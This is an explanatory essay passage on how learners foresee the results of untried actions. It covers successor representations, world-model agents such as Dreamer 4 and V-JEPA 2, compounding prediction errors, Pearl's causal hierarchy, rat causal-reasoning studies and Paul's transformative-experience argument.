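Planning takes time, because the learner has to work through each possible sequence step by step. In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a cheaper method, the successor representation. For each action, the learner stores how often it expects to visit each later situation, and it stores the reward in each situation separately. To value an action, it multiplies the expected visits by the rewards and adds up the results. After it has found the 5 in room B,

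value of going right = (0 visits to A × 1) + (1 visit to B × 5) = 5

The learner therefore goes right immediately, without simulating anything. In the full version, later visits count for less.

The method fails when the route changes. Suppose each door at the start opens onto a landing, and another door leads from the landing into a room. Someone places the learner on each landing in turn, and it discovers that the left landing now leads to room B and the right one to room A. A planner links these steps to the ones from the start and goes left to reach room B. The successor learner learned its expected visits on earlier walks from the start, so it still expects room B after going right. It therefore goes right, ends up in room A and gets a reward of 1.

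| Learner | After a reward changes | After a route changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Repeats its old choice | Repeats its old choice |
| Successor representation | Changes its choice at once | Repeats its old choice |
| Planning with a world model | Changes its choice at once | Changes its choice at once |

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to test people, much as psychologists since Edward Tolman had used mazes to test what rats know. Participants learned two sequences that ended in different rewards, then experienced only the later parts, which had changed. In one condition, the two rewards were swapped. In the other, the rewards stayed in place, but the middle step of each sequence now led to the other sequence's reward. Participants then judged which starting point was better.

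The better starting point had switched in both conditions. People who relied only on stored values would have missed both changes, and people who planned fully should have noticed both equally well. Participants adjusted in both conditions, but more to changed rewards than to changed routes. The researchers concluded that people combine something like a successor representation with some planning. Human foresight may thus depend partly on stored predictions, which can be out of date.

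### A crude map of a complex landscape

The rooms example assumes a perfect model, but real models leave things out. Gavetti and Levinthal (2000), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, used computer simulations to study how useful a poor model can be. Their simulated organisations look for a good combination of policies on an NK landscape, where N is the number of policy choices and K measures how much the payoff from one choice depends on the others. When K is 0, an organisation can improve each choice separately and will reach the best combination. As K rises, the landscape gains more local peaks on which an organisation can get stuck.

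An organisation that learns only from experience changes one policy at a time and keeps the change if results improve, like the climber in Elster's example. A forward-looking organisation also has a map of the landscape, but the map covers only some of the policies. Each point on the map represents one way of setting those policies and shows the average payoff of all the full combinations that include those settings. For example, ten yes-or-no policies can combine in 1,024 ways. A map of three of them has eight points, each an average over 128 combinations. The organisation adopts the three settings with the highest average and works out the other seven policies by trial and error.

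Gavetti and Levinthal found that even such crude maps were a powerful guide at the start of the search and limited the trial and error that followed. When the simulation included selection among organisations, those with maps tended to dominate, according to AcaWiki's *Looking forward and looking backward*, a summary of the paper. A map can help without showing the way to a peak, as long as it puts the organisation in a region where trial and error is likely to lead to a good result.

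The authors also let organisations replace one map with another. This could help an organisation notice features that the old map left out, but the organisation could also lose practical knowledge gained under that map. AcaWiki describes the effect more negatively, reporting that organisations that changed their maps did much worse than those that kept them.

The simulation is limited evidence because the modellers computed the map's averages from the landscape itself, which made them correct, whereas a real organisation would have to learn them. Averages can also mislead, since a region with poor results overall may contain the highest peak. The simulation still shows that a model can be useful without being detailed.

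### Machines that learn inside a model

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers call many different things "world models", including video generators and learned simulators. To judge what one of these systems foresees, we need to know what data it learned from and what it later did for the first time.

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games from its own play, without being given the rules of the board games. Its model predicted only what its search needed, which was rewards, the likely final result and promising moves, and not what the board would look like. With this model it could examine sequences of moves it had never played, and it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that searched with the real rules. Jinke He and colleagues later found that MuZero's model was poor at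 evaluating ways of playing that differed from its own. The search worked well partly because MuZero kept it close to moves the program already favoured.

DreamerV3 does most of its practice inside its world model. It plays for a while, improves its model from what it saw, and then trains its policy on short imagined continuations of real situations. *Nature* published the work in 2025. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports that DreamerV3 was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a planned sequence of lessons. Collecting a diamond requires gathering wood, making tools and finding iron, and takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent collected one within 100 million steps, or roughly two months of play at 20 steps a second. Imagined practice reduced the need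 for real practice, but each agent still had to make a great many mistakes in the game to build its model.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft without letting it practise in the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, which included their mouse and keyboard actions. It learned a world model that predicts the next frame, copied what the players did, and then improved its policy by trial and error inside the world model. The researchers justified ruling out practice in the game by pointing to robots, which can do damage if they practise while only partly trained.

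Hafner and colleagues then put Dreamer 4 into 1,000 new game worlds for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. Another system started from Gemma 3, a model that Google had trained on text and images, and learned to copy the same players. It made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. They also compared Dreamer 4 with a version trained without the imagined practice. Practice made the agent faster and more successful, especially on the harder items. This comparison is good evidence for the world-model view, since both versions had the same recordings and the same model. But people in the recordings had already done each task, so Dreamer 4 drew on their experience and did not have to foresee that diamonds could be worth finding.

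Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied LeCun's proposal to robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, including failed attempts, without rewards or task descriptions. They used the predictor to control arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings.

A person gives the system a picture of the desired result. The system samples many sequences of movements, predicts the summary of the scene that each would produce, and looks for the sequence whose prediction is closest to the summary of the picture. The arm carries out only the first movement before the system observes the scene again and replans. In three tests, the system brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the goal. It could also pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere,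 although it needed two extra pictures of intermediate stages. Meta, which developed the system, announced success rates of 65% to 80% for this task. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), planning with summaries takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generates pictures.

In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues reported a much larger model of this kind in *RoboJEPA*. They combined 23 collections of recordings from 12 types of robot, totalling 15,022 hours of video. Their system can plan towards a single picture of the final state, without pictures of the stages in between, and they used it on a real arm to grasp, lift and move objects. They also trained versions of different sizes and found that the error in imagined sequences fell predictably as they used more computing power, and that versions with lower error planned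 better. Only versions with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

Researchers have also begun to train systems to decide when to imagine outcomes. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a single model that proposes an action, generates a picture of the expected result, and continues planning from it. The model first learns from examples of planning, then uses success or failure on whole tasks to learn when to imagine further alternatives. In four environments, the benefit carried over to settings outside its training, and learning to compare several imagined futures improved results further.

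All these results involve new combinations or new cases. For example, the robots encountered new rooms and objects, but their movements resembled those in the recordings. None of the tests required the system to predict a kind of outcome that was missing from its data.

### How errors compound

A small error at each step can ruin a long prediction. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 steps in a row right. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so a model this accurate would almost certainly make a mistake if it simulated the whole task action by action.

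The calculation is pessimistic in some respects. Many errors don't matter; a robot can misjudge the colour of a cup, for example, and still pick it up. A system that makes a new plan after every movement, like V-JEPA 2, replaces its predictions with fresh observations before the errors can build up. This works less well when the first movement may do harm that a later plan can't undo, such as a step off the edge of a roof.

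Designers can also train the model to tolerate errors in its own predictions. Zholus and colleagues train their model to predict several steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, and its performance on this determines half of its training score. Hafner and colleagues make Dreamer 4 less sensitive to small flaws in its own output by adding a little noise to the frames it predicts from. More computing power also reduces error, but the curve Zholus and colleagues fitted to their results includes a remaining error that no amount of computing removes.

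Another answer is to predict fewer, larger steps. A person planning a journey thinks about reaching the station and catching a train, without simulating each footstep. Five such steps, each predicted with 99% accuracy, would all be right about 95% of the time, which is why LeCun wants predictions over several timescales. Dreamer 4 instead simulates a limited stretch and relies on a learned value for whatever comes afterwards. Because learned values cover the part of the future that the model can't reach, systems in practice often combine the two opposing approaches to learning in this debate.

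### Planners that exploit their models

Even a model with few errors can mislead a planner, because the planner picks the action with the best predicted result, which may be one the model overrates. Suppose the start has ten doors instead of two, all leading to empty rooms, and for each door there is a 10% chance that the model wrongly predicts a reward behind it. If the planner considers all ten, there is about a 65% chance that at least one has a falsely predicted reward, and the planner will then choose such a door. With a hundred doors this is almost certain, so more planning makes the problem worse.

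In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent exploited flaws in the model by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing. It survived for an average of about 2,090 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. The researchers then made the model's predictions more random so that the agent could not rely on particular flaws. With the best setting, it survived about 920 steps in the model and about 1,090 in the real game.

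This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, because a planner tends to choose options that it overrates. If it can safely try them, it will correct its model. A system that learns only from recordings can't make this correction before it acts, and if the action is fatal, it can't make it afterward either.

The usual safeguard is to stay close to the data. Hafner and colleagues penalise Dreamer 4's policy for moving far from what the human players did. Assran and colleagues limit each movement of their robot to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were rare in the recordings and the model predicts their results less reliably. These limits are sensible, but they reduce the freedom to choose untried actions that the model was supposed to provide.

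A planner would work better if it could detect when its model's predictions are unreliable. In MOPO, a 2020 method, Tianhe Yu and colleagues trained several models on the same data and lowered the predicted reward of actions where the predictions were uncertain. *VJEPA* proposes a version of LeCun's architecture that predicts a range of possible futures with probabilities, while existing versions predict only one. *From Generation to Simulation* notes that this proposal has so far been supported only by theory and tests on toy problems. Uncertainty estimates can also fail, since models trained on the same data may share a wrong assumption and therefore agree.

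### Predictions about what nobody has tried

Craik accepted that any model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. A model used for foresight may break down exactly where the learner has no experience. The no-free-lunch argument also applies, since a model that fits every recorded action perfectly may still be wrong about an unrecorded one.

An incorrect model can keep a learner from getting the experience that would correct it. In another maze in Sutton and Barto's textbook, a Dyna learner masters a route, and then a gap opens in a wall and creates a shorter one. The learner never uses the gap because its model still has a wall there, so no simulated trip makes that direction look worthwhile. A version of Dyna that adds a bonus for actions it has not tried for a long time does find the gap, but it does so by exploring, which carries risks.

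Dreamer 4 provides a more encouraging test. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three regions of Minecraft but gave it the players' actions for only one. They then measured how well it predicted the results of actions in the other two, which have different landscapes, blocks and items. On two measures of picture similarity, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that a model gained from having the actions for every region. What it had learned about actions in one region therefore largely carried over to regions where it had been trained only on video. In an earlier experiment without any video of one of these regions, the model predicted that region poorly.

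Defenders of world models can fairly reply that a table of stored values contains nothing about an action the learner has never taken. An uncertain prediction is more useful than none if the learner treats it as uncertain. How much a model can predict depends on what it has learned about actions, and it may not learn this from watching alone. Assran and colleagues note that after training on a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 could fill in the missing parts of a scene, but its predictions did not directly take into account the effects of an agent's actions. To plan, it also needed the robot recordings, which showed how the arm had moved between frames.

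## The view that foresight needs knowledge of causes and reusable parts

A model that has learned by observing a system can predict the system's behavior accurately until someone intervenes. Supporters of causal models conclude that, to predict the effects of a new intervention, a learner has to know what causes what. Many add that it needs this knowledge in separate parts, which it can combine to predict what will happen in situations it has never encountered.

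### Reading a barometer and pushing its needle

Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011), in *Rational Rats*, use a barometer to explain the problem. Suppose air pressure is low on 500 of 1,000 days, and the needle falls on 450 of those days and 50 of the others. Storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, whatever the needle does. Storms therefore follow 360 of the 450 needle falls on low-pressure days and 5 of the 50 on other days. In total, a storm follows a fallen needle on 365 days out of 500, or 73%.

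Now suppose someone pushes the needle down with a finger every day. Over 1,000 days there will be 400 storms on days when the pressure is low and 50 on other days, so the chance of a storm is 45%, the same as if nobody touched the barometer. The needle's position no longer indicates the pressure, because the finger sets it.

The usual notation for seeing is P(Y | X), the probability of Y in cases where X happens to hold. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes doing as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone outside the system makes X hold. For the barometer,

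P(storm | needle down) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

P(storm | do(needle down)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

When the needle falls by itself, low pressure gets a weight of 0.9, because pressure is low on 90% of the days when this happens. When someone forces the needle down, low pressure gets a weight of 0.5, because pressure is low on half of all days.

A longer record would not show how likely a storm is if someone pushes the needle down. In a world where the needle controlled the weather, a falling needle might cause low pressure 90% of the time, with low pressure on only 10% of other days and storms following low pressure as they do in ours. Every combination of needle, pressure and storm would be exactly as common as in our world, but pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 73%. People dismiss this possibility because they already know something about barometers.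 Knowing the order of events helps only a little, since the needle falls before the storm in both worlds.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which the same mistake can be deadly. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors can't see resistance, but nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure and nobody else does. The doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest.

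In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. A learner that relied on these figures would give everyone the drug, and only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug looks good in the records because the doctors chose their patients well. A system that learns from recordings of other people's actions, as Dreamer 4 does, faces this problem whenever those people acted on something that the recordings leave out.

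### Three levels of causal question

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, which Bareinboim and colleagues match to seeing, doing and imagining. They give a medical example with an answer at each level.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of patients who took the drug survived? | 74% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
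| Counterfactual | Of the patients who died untreated, what share would have survived with it? | 2% |

With a complete causal model, one can answer all three questions. For each variable, the model has a rule that gives the variable's value from its causes and from chance factors outside the model. To predict the effect of an intervention, one replaces the rule for the altered variable with a fixed value and keeps the other rules. For a counterfactual, one also keeps the chance factors as they were in the actual case, as far as the evidence reveals them.

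Experiments do not settle counterfactual questions either. Suppose that in a trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, and the rest die. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would otherwise have died and kill the half who would otherwise have lived. The trial would give the same result in both cases, so it cannot show whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it.

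Foresight mostly concerns the middle level, because the learner wants to know what will happen if it acts. Counterfactuals matter more when the learner looks back at an accident. The man in Dennett's example, who fell off a cliff while daffodils were in bloom, would learn the right lesson if he knew he would also have fallen in winter.

### The causal hierarchy theorem and ways round it

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a lower level almost never determines the level above it. Whatever system a learner observes, some other system would produce the same observations but respond differently to an intervention. Even the results of every possible experiment almost always leave some counterfactual questions open. "Almost always" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a light that always copies its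 switch. Knowing how the light responds to the switch is enough to determine what it would have done had the switch been in the other position.

The theorem rules out any method that works out the effects of interventions from observations alone, however much data or computing power it has. A system can therefore be good at predicting what comes next and still be wrong about the effects of a new action. The result doesn't apply in the same way to a robot that tries movements at random, because its data include interventions. But the robot has tested only those movements and may know little about what would happen if it cut a cable.

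Despite the theorem, a learner can still draw causal conclusions from observation by adding assumptions. The most common kind is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If the learner assumes that pressure affects both the needle and the storms, that the needle doesn't affect storms, and that nothing else affects both, it can compute the 45% from its records without touching the barometer. Bareinboim (2025) describes a general procedure for determining whether a given set of assumptions and data is enough to answer a question.

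Other assumptions let a learner discover part of the diagram. One that statisticians often make is that causal influences don't happen to cancel out exactly. Suppose rain and a garden sprinkler are unrelated overall, but on days when the path is wet, the sprinkler is less likely to have been on if it rained. From this pattern and the assumption, the learner can infer that the wet path causes neither of them. The learner still can't distinguish our barometer from the one that controls the weather, because both produce the same pattern of related and unrelated events.

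The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), doubts that Pearl's do-operator makes sense as a general construct. One difficulty is that the same change can often be made in different ways. Someone can lose ten kilograms through exercise or through illness, with very different results for their health, so "do(lose ten kilograms)" has no single effect. A learner considering an untried action therefore needs to know everything the action would change, not just the variable it is meant to change.

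### Building a situation from known parts

The parts of a causal model can be reused because an intervention on one mechanism is supposed to leave the others unchanged. Pushing a barometer's needle with a finger changes what moves the needle but not how low pressure produces storms, so the learner can keep what it knows about pressure and storms. Causal models can also be compact. Blaisdell and Waldmann point out that six events have 15 pairwise relations, but if one event is the common cause of the other five, a learner can infer all 15 from how often that cause occurs and its five links to its effects.

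In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models out of familiar parts and begin with some basic understanding of objects and other people. They cited an earlier program by Lake and two colleagues that represents a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the program could draw new versions, and human judges could tell its drawings from people's only 52% of the time, about as well as by guessing.

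Lake and colleagues contrasted this with a system that learned the Atari game Frostbite by reward. It had about 924 hours of play, compared with two for a human player, and still scored far lower. Machines have since become much better at such games. Lake and colleagues also noted that a person who knows Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or finish each level at the last moment. A learner with only stored values can't do this, but a planner with an ordinary world model can. This ability therefore doesn't show that a learner needs causal knowledge or reusable parts. The handwriting program is better evidence for reusable parts, because it needs only one example to produce something new.

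Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people predict physical events by running a rough simulation in their heads, much as a video game computes how objects move. They showed people towers of ten blocks and asked whether each would fall. Their model estimated where each block was, with some error, and simulated the effect of gravity several times. Its average answers correlated with people's answers at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model also matched people's predictions about where the blocks would land, and about whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off a table if someone bumped it. The participants had not seen these towers before, but they could build a prediction from familiar blocks and familiar physics.

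But people do not always reason this way. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues reported in 2020 that people often rated two physical events together as more likely than one of them alone. A set of simulations can't give that result, because each event happens in every simulation where both happen. People may simulate some scenes and judge others by rules of thumb.

### Evidence from the brain

Work on replay gives some idea of how a brain might combine parts. During replay, activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, rapidly represents a sequence of places or events. *Reasoning with programs in replay* describes studies in which rodents experienced two adjoining sections of a maze separately, and their replay later joined the sections into one path. When rodents could see a new area before entering it, their replay began to include paths there that they had never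 taken.

Schwartenbeck, Baram and colleagues (2023), in *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit*, studied people working out how to build a silhouette from a few basic shapes. Brain scans suggested that the hippocampus and frontal cortex represented the shapes together with their relative positions. Faster recordings of the brain's magnetic fields showed activity associated with one shape followed by activity associated with another. These sequences appeared to represent possible arrangements, and they gradually converged on the correct one.

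In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Jacob Bakermans and colleagues propose a model in which the brain represents a place by its distance and direction from things such as walls and rewards, and the hippocampus binds these descriptions together. A simulated animal that has learned how to act around walls and rewards can find its way in a new arrangement of them without further learning. A learner that stores only which place follows which would have to learn the new arrangement step by step.

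The model predicts that after an animal finds a new landmark, replay will attach information about the landmark to other places. Bakermans and colleagues tested this in two sets of recordings. Replay that started at a newly discovered landmark was associated with new activity at a distance from it, and when the landmark moved, new activity appeared at the same distance and direction from its new position. They acknowledge that combining known parts is enough only when those parts can describe the new environment perfectly. Otherwise, the animal has to learn how the environment works or acquire new parts.

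None of these brain studies shows that replay produces good choices, because the researchers observed replay without changing it. Some evidence also weighs against a simple link between replay and choice. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes experiments in which replay predicted where rats would go next, but also one in which it was unrelated to their next choice. In that experiment, replay represented places that had been rewarding or that the rats had not visited recently. Replay may train the animal for later decisions, as simulated steps train the agent in Dyna. People can also judge a new food by imagining familiar ones combined, but whether they can know its value before tasting it is a further question.

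### Poisson's bright spot

Science provides a famous example of predicting an unfamiliar result from known principles. In 1818, Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a French Academy of Sciences competition with a theory that light is a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out that, if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a round disc, which he thought absurd and presented as an objection. François Arago, another judge, tested the prediction with a metal disc 2 millimetres wide and found the spot.

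Every part of the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves that bend round the edge arrive there in step and reinforce each other. With a screen one metre behind the disc, a point an eighth of a millimetre off-centre is a quarter of a micrometre closer to one side of the edge than to the opposite side. That is half a wavelength of green light, so waves from those two sides cancel out.

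Fresnel had developed his theory from experiments with wires, slits and straight edges. Poisson applied it to a different shape and derived a bright spot that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever seen. Two astronomers had observed such a spot about a century earlier, but the scientists involved seem not to have known. This is good evidence that a theory built on past observations can predict a surprising result. The prediction didn't require a new kind of outcome, though, since everyone already knew what a bright spot looks like.

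Such successes are also easier to remember than failures. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to predict an unknown planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846 close to where he said it would be. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. The cause was a flaw in Newton's theory, which Einstein's general relativity later corrected. Both predictions came from the same well-tested principles, so Le Verrier couldn't have told from his success with Neptune that his prediction of Vulcan would fail.

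### Whether rats know what they have caused

Blaisdell and Waldmann cite many studies in which children and adults distinguish between seeing an event and producing it. *Causal reasoning in rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues, 2006) tested whether rats do too. For six days, the rats learned that a light came sometimes before a tone and sometimes before sugar water. They also heard a different sound while receiving sugar water. If they treated the light as the cause of both the tone and the sugar water, the tone would signal sugar water without causing it, as a barometer's needle signals a storm.

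The researchers then gave the rats a lever they had never seen before. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in another chamber that heard the tone at the same moments, regardless of what the partner did. A rat that only hears the tone has reason to think that the light caused it and that sugar water may be available, but a rat that produced the tone with the lever does not. As this reasoning predicts, rats that produced the tone put their noses into the feeder less often than rats that only heard it. For the sound that had directly accompanied sugar water, producing it rather than only hearing it made no difference to how often the rats checked the feeder.

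If this interpretation is right, rats can use what they learned by watching to predict the result of a new intervention. But the statistics are weak. *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (2006) reports results from 23 of the original 32 rats, and the crucial difference between the two sounds had a p-value of 0.05, the usual cutoff in psychology.

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed the simpler explanation that a rat busy with a lever has less time to check the feeder. They repeated the experiment and found that rats checked the feeder less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more during the sounds. They did not find the crucial difference between the two sounds. Blaisdell and Waldmann replied that, within each condition, rats that pressed more did not check the feeder less. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts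 of Animal Behaviour?*, answered that some rats may be more active than others, so only comparisons between conditions matter. They also acknowledged that competition between the two actions doesn't prove that rats can't reason about causes.

In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) recorded 20 rats continuously and also found that rats checked the feeder less during a sound they had produced. But those rats had checked it more often than usual shortly before pressing the lever, which neither explanation predicts. The rats that only heard the sound showed a similar pattern around their own lever presses, which had no effect. Bowers and Timberlake think rats search for food in a fixed sequence, checking openings before grabbing small objects, so the lever press only marks the stage the rat has reached.

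They also found a flaw in the original reasoning. During the test, the rats could see that the light was off, so a rat with the proposed causal model should not have expected sugar water in either case. Their own experiment left out the sound that had accompanied food directly, so they can't explain why the original rats responded differently to the two sounds. Even so, the original result is too uncertain to show that rats reason about causes.

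The evidence is better that rats can combine separate experiences of what their actions do. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, rats learned to produce a harmless sound by pressing a lever, and the researchers later paired the sound with something unpleasant. The rats then pressed less, unless the researchers had first made the unpleasant event less aversive or played the sound repeatedly without it. A rat could do this by linking the lever to the sound and the sound to the unpleasant event. This combination is new, but the rat had already pressed the lever, and it doesn't need to distinguish seeing from doing to make the links.

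### Where causal knowledge comes from

The main objection to this view is that learning from past outcomes may be enough, because a causal model can be seen as a summary of earlier trial and error, by the learner or by others. The causal hierarchy theorem also supports this objection. If observations alone can't reveal what an intervention will do, a learner must either have intervened or have assumed something about causes. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed this up as "no causes in, no causes out". A theorem about agents that cope with many changes to their environment suggests that they must have acquired a causal model, but they would still have needed experience to acquire it.

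Supporters reply that a learner can predict the results of many interventions after trying only a few. In 2005, Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to discover which of N variables affect which others, if each experiment can set several variables at random. Sixteen variables therefore need at most five experiments. If each variable has two values, there are about 43 million ways to fix some of the 16 and leave the others alone. With the causal diagram from the experiments and enough observations, the learner can predict the result of each of these interventions, nearly all of which it has never tried.

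The proof assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the variables and that there are no feedback loops. Each experiment also consists of many trials, and the learner must survive all of them to finish. When these conditions don't hold, familiar parts can behave differently together than they do separately. A doctor who has tested ten drugs separately still doesn't know which of the 45 possible pairs are dangerous, unless she also knows how the drugs act in the body.

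Even so, the reply shows how a learner can avoid some fatal experiments. A robot on a roof can push a stone over the edge, watch it hit the pavement, and infer that the same would happen to itself if it stepped off. This inference assumes that robots and stones fall in the same way, which pushing the stone doesn't test. A young bird that made the same assumption about itself would wrongly conclude that it should never leave the nest.

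## The view that some outcomes cannot be known before they are had

A causal model can help a learner predict what an action will bring about, but the learner also has to judge whether that outcome would be good. This was easy for the robot on the roof, which already rated the pavement as a bad place to land, but it is harder for a child about to taste a first olive. Supporters of the fourth view hold that a better model wouldn't help the child, who can find out what olives taste like only by eating one.

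### Hume's pineapple and Lewis's Vegemite

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, such as sensations and emotions, and ideas, the fainter copies of them that people use in thinking. A person can imagine a golden mountain without having seen one, by combining the ideas of gold and a mountain. But Hume claimed that every simple idea copies an impression the person has already had, a claim philosophers call the copy principle. He pointed out that people born blind have no idea of colour, and that nobody can form a correct idea of the taste of a pineapple without tasting one. If the copy principle is true, people can imagine new combinations of familiar sensations but not a new simple sensation.

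Hume himself described an exception to his principle. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one, and someone lays out the others from darkest to lightest. The man will notice a wider gap between two neighbouring shades, and Hume thought the man could fill it from his own imagination. Hume considered the case too unusual to justify giving up the principle. But the man is estimating the missing shade from similar ones, as learners do with any new case. Much of the later argument is about how wide a gap people can fill this way.

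The philosopher David Lewis made a claim much like Hume's in *What Experience Teaches* (1988). He had never tasted Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread, and held that no lesson, however thorough, could teach him what it tastes like. Lewis was responding to a thought experiment by Frank Jackson about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour. Most philosophers agree that Mary learns something when she first sees a ripe tomato. Lewis thought she learns no new fact but gains the abilities to imagine, recognise and remember red. If he is right, Mary can't imagine red from the facts alone, so she can't use her imagination to predict whether she would like it.

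### Paul's argument about choice

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and nothing else could have taught them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) and a paper about having children, she argues that people cannot rationally choose such an experience by considering what it would be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out her argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

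1. Some decisions, such as whether to have a child, may lead to an experience that would be epistemically transformative for the person deciding.
2. Before having such an experience, the person does not know what it would be like.
3. Someone who does not know what an experience would be like cannot rationally judge how valuable it would be for them.
4. Someone who cannot judge this value cannot rationally choose between an option that leads to the experience and one that doesn't.
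5. Therefore, people cannot make some decisions rationally, including the decision whether to have a child.

Paul's main target is decision theory, which recommends the option with the highest expected value. Suppose someone who tries durian, a fruit that some people love and others find revolting, has an even chance of enjoying it or feeling sick. If enjoying it is worth 4 and feeling sick is worth −2, the expected value of trying it is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. Paul's argument implies that a person who has never tasted durian has no rational basis for either the 4 or the −2, so they can't calculate the expected value.

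Dougherty and colleagues point out that the argument applies to far more than parenthood. A first date has a small chance of leading to a child, so anyone deciding whether to accept would need a value for that outcome too. Almost any decision could lead to a new kind of experience, so if the argument were sound, decision theory would be of little use. Paul later concentrated on very important choices.

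Experiences can also change what people want. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire and might then love drinks that now disgust them. Even if they correctly predict that they would be happy as a vampire, they still have to decide whether to judge the change by their present preferences or by the vampire's. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, using evidence about how an experience has changed other people. Paul objects that this treats a future self like somebody else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

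### Judging an experience from other evidence

Dougherty and colleagues reject step 3 because knowing what an experience is like differs from knowing how valuable it is. People who have never been in solitary confinement don't know what a year of it feels like, but they can be confident that it is bad.

Three kinds of evidence can help a person predict whether she will like an experience she has never had. The first is what other people report. Suppose a funfair offers free entry to a "Mystery Closet", which gives visitors an experience that almost nobody has had before, and thousands of visitors all say they greatly valued it. A newcomer has excellent reason to go in, though she has no idea what will happen. The second is how others behave. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog, but a dog bounding across a beach and wagging its tail is obviously enjoying itself. The third is how similar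 the new experience is to ones she has already had. Someone who hates soy sauce and anchovies, and hears that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, can expect to dislike it.

They also think Paul's examples mix two kinds of ignorance. Mary may not know what seeing red is like, and she may not know whether it will frighten or delight her. The second is ordinary uncertainty about which of several things will happen, which decision theory is designed to handle.

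Paul has replied that a person making an important choice about their own life should choose authentically, which means judging for themselves how valuable each outcome would be. She finds it bizarre for a woman who has always thought a child would make her miserable to have one because surveys show that parents are happy. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, because the woman is still trying to satisfy her own preferences and the surveys are evidence about whether a child would do so.

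A more practical difficulty is that reports may come from people unlike the person deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss in which half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. Because this kind of experience is new to her, she may not know which of her characteristics affect that chance.

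Dougherty and colleagues still have the stronger argument about step 3, because people can judge some experiences they have never had. However, two of their three methods require someone else to have had the experience. The first person to taste a fruit can't ask anyone about it or watch anyone eat it, so they can judge it only by its similarity to foods they know.

### Building up to an experience in imagination

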